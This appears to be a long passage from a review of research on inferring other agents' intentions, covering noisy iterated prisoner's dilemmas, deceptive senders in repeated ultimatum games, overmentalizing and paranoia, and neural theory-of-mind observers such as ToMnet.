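The main experiments consisted of 30 games of 5,000 rounds for each pairing and noise rate. Against Tit-for-Tat at 10% noise, the intention-tracking player reached mutual cooperation in about 70% of rounds. Two Tit-for-Tat players would both cooperate in 25% of rounds in the long run. The researchers also report that the intention-tracking player had a consistent advantage over the move-tracking player.

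That advantage was small in the shorter games the researchers used to choose the players' settings, which lasted 1,000 rounds and were repeated five times. With the chosen settings, each player averaged 2.57 points a round against Tit-for-Tat at 10% noise, and mutual cooperation was 63% for the intention-tracking player and 57% for the move-tracking one. The benefit of inferring intentions may therefore take thousands of rounds to become substantial.

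In the shorter self-play games, the two players respond differently to noise. The figures are rates of mutual cooperation, again with the adopted settings.

| Noise | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-tracking | 92% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 13% | 14% |
| Move-tracking | 92% | 64% | 57% | 46% | 33% | 15% |

Inferring intentions helps at noise levels up to 10% and hurts at 15% and 20%. The intention-tracking player cooperates half as much at 15% noise as at 10%, while the move-tracking player's cooperation declines gradually.

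Intention-tracking players with a five-round window cooperated much less when they updated their model of the partner more often. At 10% noise, mutual cooperation fell from 74% to 17% when they updated it every five rounds instead of every 50. A short run of accidents can distort a frequently updated model, and the player acts on the distortion before later rounds can correct it.

The information-seeking terms were also essential. Without them, neither player cooperated with Tit-for-Tat in more than 20% of rounds at any noise rate above zero. A player that considers only payoffs has little reason to test whether a hostile partner would return to cooperation, so it never collects the evidence that might change its estimate of the partner's intentions.

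The researchers repeated the experiment in the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither player suffered a sudden collapse there, and inferring intentions brought little advantage. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, so it matters less whether a desertion was deliberate.

### Misread intent and intent created by retaliation

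The researchers argue that the collapse results from accurate inference. Suppose players A and B both intend to cooperate, but A's move misfires. At 15% noise, with the learned value of p, B puts the probability of a deliberate defection at 64%, wrongly infers that A meant it, and decides to defect in the next round. A correctly infers that B's defection was deliberate and retaliates. B then correctly infers that A now means to defect as well.

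B misread the accident as deliberate. The later defections really are deliberate, but B's retaliation caused them. If B had read its partner's intentions better, that could have prevented the first retaliation. Better reading would not end the quarrel afterwards, because each player would only become more certain, correctly, that the other intends to defect. To end the quarrel, one player has to cooperate even though it rightly expects the other to defect, as a generous or experimenting player sometimes does.

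Over-attribution is defined as a departure from what the evidence supports, so even B's first inference may not be an error. If 0.761 is the right prior and 15% is the right noise rate, then 64% is the right answer and B was just unlucky. The researchers' claim therefore depends on whether the prior is right.

An agent can also mistake retaliation for hostile intent when there is no noise. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), a language model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against Tit-for-Tat, which defected only in reply to the model's own defections. The average probability the model assigned to its opponent being Tit-for-Tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook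 its opponent for one that always defects.

However, the model's inference may have been sound. Its input covered only the ten most recent rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is playing Tit-for-Tat or always defecting. Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that a low probability for the true type is therefore not always an inference error. The model could have distinguished the two types by cooperating once and observing the opponent's next move.

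### How accurate is the accurate inference?

Changing the intention-tracking players' starting assumptions greatly changed how often they cooperated. At 15% noise, players that began with equal probabilities for all changes of intention cooperated in 26% of rounds, compared with 71% for those that initially expected reciprocity and 14% for those that initially expected defection. The noise, the payoffs and the method of inference were the same in all three cases. Two players that end in mutual defection may well have inferred each other's intentions correctly, but their initial expectations helped to create those intentions.

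A player that starts with p = 0.5 will also judge early defections harshly. The formula then gives an accident a probability of ε, so at 15% noise the player is 85% sure that the first defection was deliberate. This counts as over-attribution if an even chance of hostility was an unreasonable first guess. The researchers chose that starting point, and the player had no evidence for it.

The two hypotheses in the five-round formula are also very coarse. At 10% noise, the formula assigns a 39% probability to a partner that intends to defect in all five rounds. If the partner's intentions were independent from round to round, with p = 0.907, that probability would be about 7 in a million. Almost all of the 39% belongs to partners that deliberately defect once or twice.

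Such partners are much harder to recognise than steady defectors. At 15% noise, a partner that means to defect exactly once in five rounds stays within the limit of two defections about 91% of the time, close to the 97% for a steady cooperator. Noise can therefore be distinguished almost perfectly from hostility only when the choice is between a steady cooperator and a steady defector.

The researchers checked their formula against a version that includes these mixed cases, and report that the limit falls by at most one defection. But for p = 0.907 and 10% noise, their check starts from a limit of one, although the formula gives two. In the fuller version, a single observed defection leaves a 49.7% probability that all five intentions were cooperative, so the limit drops from two to none. That defection is still slightly more likely to be an accident than not, so the lower limit doesn't justify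 retaliating after one defection. Whether the partner intended to cooperate every time is therefore a poor test for deciding how to respond.

The same problem affects the explanation of the collapse. A value of 0.26 for p⁵ means that the partner will probably intend at least one defection in five rounds, not that the partner is hostile. A player with p = 0.761 still expects the partner to intend cooperation in about three rounds out of four.

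If falling survival probabilities caused the collapse, players with longer windows should cooperate less, because p^h shrinks as the window length h grows. At 15% noise, it falls from 0.76 for a one-round window to about 0.07 for a ten-round one. In the shorter games, though, cooperation barely changed, at 38% with a one-round window and 37% with a ten-round one. At 10% noise, the ten-round players cooperated as often as the five-round players (74%), even though p¹⁰ is only 0.38. The comparison is imperfect, because the values of p come from five-round players, and players with other windows may have learned different values. Still, these results make the close match between p⁵ and observed cooperation less convincing. The researchers also caution that three data points cannot establish the relationship.

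A sudden collapse may not require players to infer each other's intentions. Move-tracking players do not model hidden intentions, yet when those with a three-round window updated their model every five rounds, cooperation in self-play fell from 99% without noise to 17% at 5% noise. Rapid learning from noisy moves was enough to ruin their cooperation, so part of the collapse among intention-tracking players may also come from how they learn.

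### A partner that keeps changing

Both kinds of player assume that the partner follows a fixed policy, which they can learn by counting its moves. Tit-for-Tat does follow a fixed policy, responding the same way however often its partner retaliates, but in self-play each player revises its policy in response to the other. The counts then combine moves from before and after a period of retaliation, so old defections continue to lower the prior probability of cooperation.

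The researchers acknowledge that the players' models are wrong in this respect and that the error compounds as the players adapt to each other. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the collapse is not a failure of inference. The players may judge each other's current intentions correctly and still misunderstand where those intentions come from. The researchers suggest giving evidence less weight as it ages, or having each player look for points where its partner's behaviour changed.

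Another option is to model the partner as a learner. Soltanian and Zhang (2026) did this in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* for agents that infer each other's objectives while they interact. Their method outperformed baselines that ignored the other agent's learning. They did not study accidental defections, but their result supports the suspicion that assuming a partner's policy is fixed hurts performance when both sides learn.

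The comparison between the two players is also uneven, because only the intention-tracking player knew the noise rate. The researchers reply that this knowledge would be useless to a player that cannot represent intentions. But they report that a move-tracking player recovers much of the advantage if its starting assumptions reflect the noise, although it then learns with a bias and underestimates the noise. Some of the benefit credited to inferring intentions therefore comes from knowing how often moves misfire, which a player outside a simulation would first have to estimate.

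### Players that allow for justified retaliation

The intention-tracking player infers what its partner intends but has no model of what the partner believes, so it cannot consider whether the partner is defecting because it thinks it has been attacked. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, argue that players need this kind of recursive reasoning to distinguish justified retaliation from selfishness.

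In one example game, a player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If Alice keeps her point in the first round, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, he also considers that she may be cooperative and responding to his refusal. Bob interprets the same act differently because he takes into account what Alice has seen him do.

Their player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, adds its partner's payoff to its own, weighted by the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

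value = own payoff + P(partner is the same type) × partner's payoff

It starts with this probability at 0.5 and updates it after each move, using the true error rate. To avoid an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, it assumes that both players have seen the same events and would draw the same conclusions from them.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution, where more successful types spread through a population of ten. It competed with selfish players and unconditional altruists in games whose payoffs changed with each interaction. When each pair interacted nine times, it outcompeted the selfish type at error rates below 30%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it also sustained cooperation at higher error rates than Tit-for-Tat and other classic strategies did in populations without it.

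Players can thus infer each other's intentions under considerable noise without a collapse, but the result does not show why. Unlike the intention-tracking player, the Bayesian Reciprocator models beliefs, cares about its partner's payoff and chooses among a few fixed types that include the true one. Its games were also much shorter, so a quarrel had less time to become permanent.

Its assumption that all players observe the same thing makes it vulnerable to errors of perception. In games where players meet only once but watch each other's interactions, cooperation could survive action errors in more than 20% of moves, because everyone saw the same error. When observers sometimes misperceived a move instead, selfish players took over at an error rate of 7.5%, because each observer assumed that the others had seen what it had seen, and their beliefs diverged.

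Mutual inference can also push players towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to adapt to different opponents within a single episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which a player steers its partner into cooperating on unequal terms. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

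Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated predicting a partner from valuing its payoff. Their active inference players saw every move without error but chose their own moves with some randomness. A parameter λ set the weight each player gave to its partner's payoff, from 0 (only its own payoff counts) to 1 (only its partner's counts). At λ = 0, adding a learned model of the partner did not materially increase cooperation. When both players had the same λ, they both cooperated in more than 50% of rounds from about λ = 0.4 and in more than 80% by λ = 0.5.

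Pairs with λ = 0.7 quickly returned to cooperation after an isolated defection, while pairs with a low λ typically remained in mutual defection. Concern for the partner can therefore restore cooperation even when each player correctly expects the other to defect. This concern also makes a player easy to exploit. A player with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that always defected, and earned 5 points less than the partner each round. Its model could predict the defections, but because λ was fixed, it kept cooperating anyway.

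## A strategic reasoner facing a simple or random partner

The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids an endless series of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that both players draw the same conclusions. Other agents reason through a fixed number of layers of "I think that you think", called their depth of mentalizing. More depth helps against a partner that is also reasoning strategically, but can lead an agent to see a scheme where there is none.

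*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes the danger of what it calls overmentalizing, which is reasoning as if a partner were more sophisticated than it is. The paper's example is a friend who does not wave back in the street. Perhaps the friend did not see you. A deeper explanation is that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, and a still deeper one is that the friend followed you there, planning to upset you by pretending not to see you. Overmentalizing overlaps with over-attribution of intent but is not the same, because the partner may still have a goal, only a simpler one than the agent assumes.

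### Four levels in an ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues simulated a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. A receiver can reject a poor offer to get better ones later, but this works only if the sender responds to rejection.

Each player values its share only above a threshold, which is 0.1 or 0.5 for senders and 0 or 0.35 for receivers. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing by keeping half the money, so it will offer at most 0.5. The players also differ in depth of reasoning: senders are at odd levels and receivers at even ones.

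| Level | Player | What it considers possible | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Sender | Has no model of the receiver | Offers at random, or reacts to the last response |
| 0 | Receiver | A random sender or a threshold sender of level −1 | Works out the type and bargains if that can help |
| 1 | Sender | A level-0 receiver with beliefs about the sender | Manipulates those beliefs |
| 2 | Receiver | A level-1 sender or a random one | Looks for the manipulation and counters it |

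The random sender makes every offer with equal probability, whatever the receiver does. The level −1 threshold sender starts by offering nothing. It raises its offer after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance, without considering what the receiver might be thinking.

All players except the random sender choose by a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, equivalent to β = 100, so they almost always take the action they value most. The other players know this temperature. Alon and colleagues ran each pairing with 20 random seeds and averaged the results. An earlier pilot by Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, gave similar results with shorter games, a higher temperature and receivers without thresholds.

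### Why a sender imitates randomness

A level-0 receiver can usually identify a sender of level −1 from its first offer. If offers come in steps of 0.1, a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers about 9% of the time. A threshold sender opens with an offer of 0 almost every time, and with 0.1 only about once in 22,000 games. If the receiver initially considers the random sender and the two threshold types equally likely, an opening offer of 0.1 makes it about 99.9% sure that the sender is random. An opening offer of 0 lowers the probability of a random sender from one third to about 4%.

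The receiver then adapts to the type of sender. Against a threshold sender, it rejects offers until they have risen far enough. A receiver with a threshold of 0 accepts 0.5, while one with a threshold of 0.35 holds out for more. Against a random sender, the receiver loses only the current offer by rejecting it, so it accepts anything above its own threshold.

A level-1 sender can predict all of this. It wants the receiver to stop bargaining, and the receiver stops when it thinks the sender is random. The sender therefore opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would rarely make, and then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will accept.

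The repeated offers do not reveal the sender's strategy to the level-0 receiver. A random sender would make twelve identical offers with probability (1/11)¹², the same as for any other sequence of twelve, although a person might find them suspicious. A threshold sender would have lowered its offer after each acceptance, so the receiver has no better explanation than chance.

A level-2 receiver accounts for this trick and uses its own. If its threshold is 0, it rejects low offers to look like a level-0 receiver with a threshold of 0.35. This leads a level-1 sender with a threshold of 0.5 to raise its offers, but never above 0.4. It has little effect on a sender with a threshold of 0.1, whose offers were already higher.

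### A random sender under suspicion

The level-2 receiver knows about the trick, so it is slow to recognise a sender that really is random. It needed 5 rounds on average, compared with 2 for the level-0 receiver.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a level-1 sender opens with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, each with a probability of 25%, and that the receiver initially gives equal probability to a random sender and to level-1 senders with each of the two thresholds. A random sender then opens with 0.3. A level-0 receiver would be practically certain that the sender is random, because no threshold sender would start so high. A level-2 receiver would lower the probability of a random sender from 33% to about 15%, because a deceiver would also choose 0.3. The level-2 receiver has to wait for offers that a deceiver would have no reason to make, such as 0.8.

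Alon and colleagues describe this as scepticism towards random behaviour. Whether it counts as over-attribution depends on how common deceivers are. If two thirds of senders are level-1 deceivers, the receiver is right to be 85% sure of deception after an offer of 0.3, and the delay is reasonable to accept in order to avoid being fooled. If only one sender in ten is a deceiver and the rest are random, the receiver should be only about 23% sure after the same offer. In that case, a receiver that starts from equal probabilities gives a reasonable suspicion far too much weight, as does an agent that assumes too little noise.

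The suspicion is also temporary. The level-2 receiver considers the possibility of a random sender, so with enough evidence it correctly concludes that the sender is random.

### A responsive sender mistaken for a random one

With a threshold sender, the level-2 receiver makes the opposite error, and the error lasts. The receiver expects either a strategic level-1 sender or a random one, so it does not consider a threshold sender, which wants money but has no model of its partner. When a threshold sender opens by offering nothing, the receiver judges that offer very unlikely to come from a level-1 sender, which would avoid being taken for a threshold sender. A random sender makes the offer about 9% of the time, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random.

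An agent whose hypothesis space doesn't include a random partner will infer a goal even from coin flips. Here the receiver's hypothesis space includes a random partner but not a simple purposeful one, so the receiver concludes that a sender with a goal is acting at random. Overestimating the sender's sophistication thus leads the receiver to attribute too little intent to it.

The receiver accepts most of the poor offers because it thinks the sender is random. The threshold sender improves its offers only after a rejection, so they stay low. The receiver would collect 1.2 units by accepting 0.1 in every round, but 3.5 by rejecting offers of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and then accepting 0.5 for the remaining seven rounds. A receiver with a threshold of 0.35 should lose less, since it rejects lower offers whatever it believes about the sender, and each rejection leads the sender to offer more.

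Such a belief is self-sealing, because acting on it keeps the receiver from seeing evidence against it. Alon and colleagues point out that the receiver never makes the sender reveal that it can be influenced. Accepting seems sensible in every round, and nothing the receiver observes suggests that rejecting would have worked.

Even after rejecting a few offers, the receiver might still misidentify the sender. It would see the offers rise one step at a time, but a random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other. The rise is evidence against randomness only if another hypothesis predicts it better. A level-1 sender also raises its offers when it thinks it faces a demanding receiver, so the level-2 receiver might suspect that the sender is strategic and start bargaining. It would earn more but still be wrong about the sender. To identify the sender correctly, it would have to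 add the simple sender to its hypotheses.

### When purposeful senders are noisy too

Alon and colleagues repeated the simulations with a temperature of 1.0, which makes the players' choices depend much less on their goals. By the same calculation as before, a threshold sender makes a first offer of nothing about 14% of the time, compared with 9% for a random sender, so the first offer reveals little. The level-0 receiver could barely identify the sender's type. A level-1 sender still deceived it, but the receiver was less certain than before.

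The level-2 receiver now inferred that a random sender was a level-1 sender that had a low threshold and was choosing noisily, rather than suspecting a trick. It ruled out a high threshold because the offers were too generous. Alon and colleagues describe this as attributing the random behaviour to a benign partner.

They conclude that noise is necessary for the false belief in malice but not sufficient, because the agent must also regard the noise as intentional. They go further and call ambiguous behaviour and presumed intentionality together "necessary and sufficient" for maladaptive overmentalizing. The comparison does support the need for presumed intentionality, since the level-2 receiver saw a possible trick when it believed purposeful senders choose precisely, and an innocent explanation when it believed they choose erratically.

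However, the random sender played the same way at both temperatures. The temperature changed only the receiver's model of purposeful senders, so the experiment varied how easily the receiver could attribute random behaviour to noise, not how random the behaviour was. The level-0 receiver never suspected deception because it has no concept of a sender that manipulates beliefs, so the design guaranteed that only a receiver with that concept could suspect it.

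The threshold sender is a more serious problem for the claim. At a temperature of 0.01, its behaviour is almost noiseless, yet overmentalizing harms the receiver most against this sender. Ambiguity is therefore not necessary for overmentalizing to do harm. Two temperatures in a single game also seem too few to show that the two conditions are sufficient in general.

The receiver also over-attributes intent when it assumes more decision noise. It infers a friendlier sender instead of a malicious one, but still attributes preferences and a model of its partner to that sender, even though the offers came from a random number generator.

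### When it pays to assume a mind

A player can also do worse by seeing no intention behind a partner's moves. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) tested this with people who did not know they were playing against artificial opponents. These opponents included recursive Bayesian agents called k-ToM, where k is the depth of mentalizing.

A 0-ToM agent estimates how likely its opponent is to choose each option, allowing for these probabilities to change gradually, but attributes no beliefs to the opponent. A 1-ToM agent assumes it faces a 0-ToM agent. It estimates what that opponent currently expects it to do, predicts the opponent's move from this, and responds to the predicted move. A 2-ToM agent allows for opponents of level 0 or 1 and learns from their moves which it is facing. Agents of level 1 and above also have to learn how noisily their opponent chooses.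 Other researchers have since tested language models against k-ToM opponents.

The 26 people in the analysis each played two versions of the same simple task. In one, they played hide-and-seek, guessing whether a hider was behind a wall or a tree. The laboratory did not allow lying, so the instructions said only that they would play against four different players, and they sat in a room with other participants. In the other version, they chose between two slot machines. In each version, they played one 60-round session against each of four programs: 0-ToM, 1-ToM, 2-ToM and a random program that chose one option 65% of the time.

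Averaged over the four programs, people finished hide-and-seek with 1.79 more correct guesses than incorrect ones, and the slot machines with 1.28 fewer. Both results differed significantly from zero, but the effect was small. People were right about 51.5% of the time in hide-and-seek and 48.9% on the slot machines. The effect was largest against 1-ToM. The artificial mentalizers could predict and beat people who thought they were gambling.

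Devaine and colleagues also compared 13 models of how people might have made their choices. Models in which players reason about an opponent's beliefs best explained the choices in hide-and-seek, while models without this reasoning best explained the choices on the slot machines. Among the mentalizing models, 2-ToM described about twice as many people as 1-ToM. In questionnaires afterwards, most people reported adapting to their opponent in hide-and-seek but looking for patterns over time with the slot machines.

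Against the random program, people did equally well in hide-and-seek and with the slot machines, so assuming a mind where there was none did not measurably hurt their scores. Always choosing the more common option would have earned about 18 points over 60 rounds. The published averages imply that people earned no more than about 7 in hide-and-seek, given that they roughly broke even with 2-ToM and seemed to beat both 0-ToM and 1-ToM. Since their results with the slot machines were similar, the belief that they faced a human player does not explain why they took so little advantage of the program's bias.

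The experiment leaves the value of mentalizing uncertain. People always played hide-and-seek first, so tiredness might have hurt their results with the slot machines. They may also have expected slot machines not to respond to their choices, and might have done better after a hint that the machines followed a hidden rule. The effect of the social version did not differ significantly between the programs, so the lack of an effect against the random program is weak evidence that mentalizing alone produced the benefit.

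### Estimating how deeply a partner thinks

The level-2 receiver misjudges the threshold sender because it considers only the random sender and strategic senders one level below itself. Alon and colleagues suggest letting it consider every lower level, each with some prior probability. The k-ToM agents already work this way, which should let a 2-ToM agent recognise a simpler opponent. But an agent that does this has to simulate many more possible partners.

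An agent can also adjust how deeply it reasons about its partner's mind. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue that the agent should first decide, as a separate step, whether to reason about the partner's mind at all and, if so, how deeply.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, built agents of this kind from a language model. Their numbering starts at level 0 for an agent that does not model its partner, which Alon and colleagues would call level −1. In the simplest test, two agents choose between options A and B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points each whenever their choices differ. Each agent remembers only its partner's last choice, and the two start from a round in which they chose the same option.

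If both have just chosen A, the levels respond as follows:

- A level-0 agent reacts to the partner's last choice and switches to B.
- A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- A level-2 agent expects its partner to reason like level 1 and stay with A, so it switches to B.

Agents one level apart coordinated immediately and scored the maximum of 75 points. A level-2 agent and a level-0 agent scored nothing, because both kept switching at the same time. Their interests were identical, but the level-2 agent overestimated its partner's depth of reasoning and credited it with a prediction it had never made.

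The adaptive agent simulates a partner of each level, counts how often each simulation wrongly predicts the real partner's move, and follows the most accurate one. It scored 70 to 75 points with partners of all three levels. When two such agents played each other, they scored nothing, because both kept adjusting in the same way. When they instead chose among the simulated partners with some randomness, they scored between 64 and 68 points.

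Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with a greedy planner and a trained agent in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup together. The adaptive agent mostly treated both as level 0, so it did not attribute strategic depth to partners that showed no sign of it. But its three hypotheses do not include a purely random partner, so the experiment does not show whether the agent would recognise one.

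Mismatched levels mattered less when Mu and colleagues raised the language model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 and added a third option. Mismatched pairs then scored between 35 and 66 points. Two agents choosing at random among three options would average 50, because their choices would differ two times in three. The researchers changed the temperature and the number of options together, so how much each contributed is unclear.

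### Detecting a partner outside the model

An agent that cannot represent its partner's strategy may still notice that the partner does not behave like any partner it knows. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gave this ability to a level-0 receiver in the same ultimatum game. When the receiver lacked it, a level-1 sender posing as random kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

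The receiver simulates many games with each type of sender it knows and makes two checks in every round:

- **Typical behaviour.** It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. Twelve identical offers compress much better than a typical random sequence, so this check catches a repetition that Bayes' rule overlooks.
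- **Expected reward.** It compares its total earnings with its earnings in the simulated games. Earnings that are unusually low, or unusually high, count against the type.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and rejects all further offers. These rejections hurt both players, and the level-1 sender can foresee them, so it has a reason to avoid them. The sender still posed as random but had to vary its offers and share more of the money. In the illustrated games, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

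The protection can fail when the sender really is random. Alon and colleagues tested 25 combinations of settings and found that strict settings made the receiver mistake a random sender, which had no intentions, for an impostor. The receiver then rejected everything and lost money. No combination was best against every kind of sender.

The settings behind the 40% reduction already look strict. As published, the algorithm's reward check accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A random sender would fall outside that range about 60% of the time in each round, and a single failure rules it out for good. Much of the receiver's protection may therefore come at the expense of falsely accusing random senders.

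Such a false alarm makes the receiver's behaviour look like over-attribution, but the receiver infers only that the sender is of an unknown kind, not what the sender is planning. It then acts as if it were being exploited. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model or a noisy partner could trigger the same reaction. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that weak evidence would not end the relationship.

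The checks could also expose the level-2 receiver's self-sealing belief. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so 12 accepted offers should add up to about 6 units. A total of 1.2 would be more than four standard deviations too low, a clear sign that the sender is not random. But if the receiver then rejected every offer, it would gain nothing from the discovery, because it would also turn down the better offers that a threshold sender would make in response. The receiver would do better to reject a few offers and see how the sender responds.

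### A hypothesis about paranoia

Paranoia, the belief that others intend to harm you, ranges from mild suspicion in the general population to persecutory delusions in illnesses such as schizophrenia. In their work on maladaptive mentalizing, Alon and colleagues propose that paranoia may come from applying strategic reasoning to people who are acting sincerely, rather than from an inability to reason about other minds. They have tested this idea only in simulations.

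Some findings on paranoia in people fit this pattern. According to *Conjecturing Harmful Intent and Preemptive Strike in Paranoia*, people with more paranoid thoughts are more likely to see hostile intentions behind negative events with ambiguous causes. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* describes an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money. Participants with higher paranoia scores were more likely to suspect competitive or harmful intentions, even when a competitive division would have cost the other player money, and they did so to a similar degree whatever the cost.

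These results show a tendency to infer harm, but not that deep recursion causes it. A person who thinks only one step ahead would show the same tendency if they assigned harm a high prior probability. The lack of any effect of cost fits this simpler explanation at least as well, and the researchers interpret it as a lower default threshold for detecting social threats.

The simulations also differ from paranoia in that no single one produced a lasting belief in malice. The level-2 receiver suspects deception for a few rounds and then recognises the random sender. Its lasting false belief is that a responsive partner is random and cannot be influenced, which resembles helplessness more than persecution. Like a person who avoids perceived threats, the receiver misses the evidence that would correct it, but it does so by complying rather than by staying away.

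Alon and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the explanations. People would play the ultimatum game for at least 12 rounds against computer partners that reason at different depths. The researchers predict that people with high paranoia will reason too deeply about simple partners but do as well as anyone else against a deceptive level-1 sender. They expect patients with persecutory delusions to make the same errors more often and take longer to adjust. Evidence from patients would be especially useful because experiments on persecutory thinking in clinical groups remain scarce, as *Schizophrenia and Increased Distrust-Based Competitiveness in Interpersonal Interactions* notes.

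## Neural observers trained to predict other agents

The receivers in the ultimatum game could consider only the kinds of sender that a researcher had listed. A neural network can instead learn what partners are like by observing many of them. Its expectations depend on which agents it observed in training. If none of them behaved randomly, it may attribute a habit or a goal to the first random agent it observes.

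Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced this approach with a network called ToMnet. It watches an agent in a few past episodes and predicts what the agent will do in a new one. It has three parts:

- The character net condenses the agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers.
- The mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
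- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current situation and outputs a probability for each possible next action.

During training, the network's weights encode what the agents have in common and so act as a prior, while the character summary describes one individual and acts as a posterior. ToMnet learns from examples whether agents plan more or less rationally, which Baker and colleagues had to assume.

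### Habit and chance in random agents

The agents in the first experiment had no goals. They stood in grids of 11 by 11 squares and could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each agent had a fixed probability for each action, which was the same wherever it stood.

The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how even the probabilities in each set tend to be. With α = 0.01, almost every agent takes one particular action nearly all the time. With α = 3, agents usually mix several actions.

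Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate observer on each population, using 1,000 agents. The observer saw up to ten past actions of an agent, each in a different grid, and predicted the agent's first action in a new grid. The ideal prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

P(action) = (α + times this action was observed) / (5α + all actions observed)

Suppose the observer has seen an agent move left once. If α = 0.01, the probability that it will move left again is 1.01/1.05, or about 96%. If α = 3, it is 4/16, or 25%. The table gives the ideal probability of another repeat after a run of identical actions. The last column is for an observer that expects both populations to be equally common.

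| Identical actions observed | α = 0.01 | α = 3 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| 2 | 98% | 29% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 40% | 99% |

An observer trained on near-deterministic agents therefore infers a fixed habit from a single action. But an agent from the α = 3 population will repeat that action only a quarter of the time.

Rabinowitz and colleagues confirmed that ToMnet learned close approximations of these predictions, and that each observer predicted its own population better than the other. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and large when the observer gives a low probability to something that happens often. By this measure, mistaking chance for habit causes a larger error than the reverse. After seeing one action, an ideal observer has an average error on α = 3 agents of about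 2.0 if its prior is for near-deterministic agents, compared with 0.12 if its prior matches the population. When the agents are near-deterministic and the prior is for α = 3 agents, the error is 1.3, compared with 0.15 for the matching prior.

An ideal observer soon corrects the mistake. After the agent moves left and then up, the observer that expects α = 0.01 gives each of those actions a 49% probability, and after ten evenly spread actions it gives each of the five a 20% probability. It can recover because its prior gives every possible policy some probability, whereas an observer that leaves the random partner out of its list of explanations gives that partner none.

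A trained network may recover less well. In the near-deterministic population, an agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of using all five actions within ten moves. ToMnet trained on about 640,000 examples in this experiment, so it had almost certainly never seen such an agent and would not have learned how to respond to one. The researchers tested observers on the unfamiliar population after one past action and after five.

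An observer trained on both populations together learned to expect two kinds of agent. In the ideal case, the observer learns nothing from one action about which kind the agent is, but a second, different action makes it about 95% sure that the agent belongs to the more random population. Including random agents in training thus has the same benefit as adding a random partner to a list of hypotheses.

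These results clearly show the effect of a misleading prior, but they are only indirect evidence of over-attribution of intent. ToMnet predicted actions and did not report goals, so its error was that it overestimated how regular the behaviour was.

### Observers of purposeful agents

In further experiments, each agent strongly preferred one of four objects and planned an optimal route to it. ToMnet learned to predict an agent's choice of object from a single past episode. Even before it had seen an agent act, it predicted sensible behaviour, such as moving away from corners. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not report testing this observer on random agents, so they left open whether it would have inferred a goal from random movements.

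The training population also affected how readily the observer inferred a preference. The researchers heavily penalised movement for 20% of the agents, which then usually went to the nearest object. An observer trained on this mixed population treated a long detour as strong evidence that the agent wanted the object at the end of it. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the observer predicted that it would take a nearby object again, whichever object that was. An observer trained without these agents would have had no reason to discount the choice of a nearby object as evidence of preference.

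ToMnet could also learn not to infer a preference. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning and made some of them blind to the maze. The blind agents received a reward for one particular object but could not seek it out. One version of ToMnet learned to recognise them, and its estimate of their preferred object stayed at the prior.

A wrong summary of an agent's character can make predictions less accurate than having no summary. For agents that were not in its training data, ToMnet's average error in predicting the next action was 0.73, compared with 1.12 for a version without the character and mental state nets. Giving the full network another agent's character summary raised the error to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 for treating all five actions as equally likely.

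ToMnet somewhat overestimated what agents knew. The researchers sometimes swapped objects while an agent was in the maze. A swap outside the agent's sight did not change its next move. ToMnet, which was given a view of the whole maze, learned that distant swaps mattered less, but still predicted that some of them would affect the agent's behaviour.

### Partners that always go to the same place

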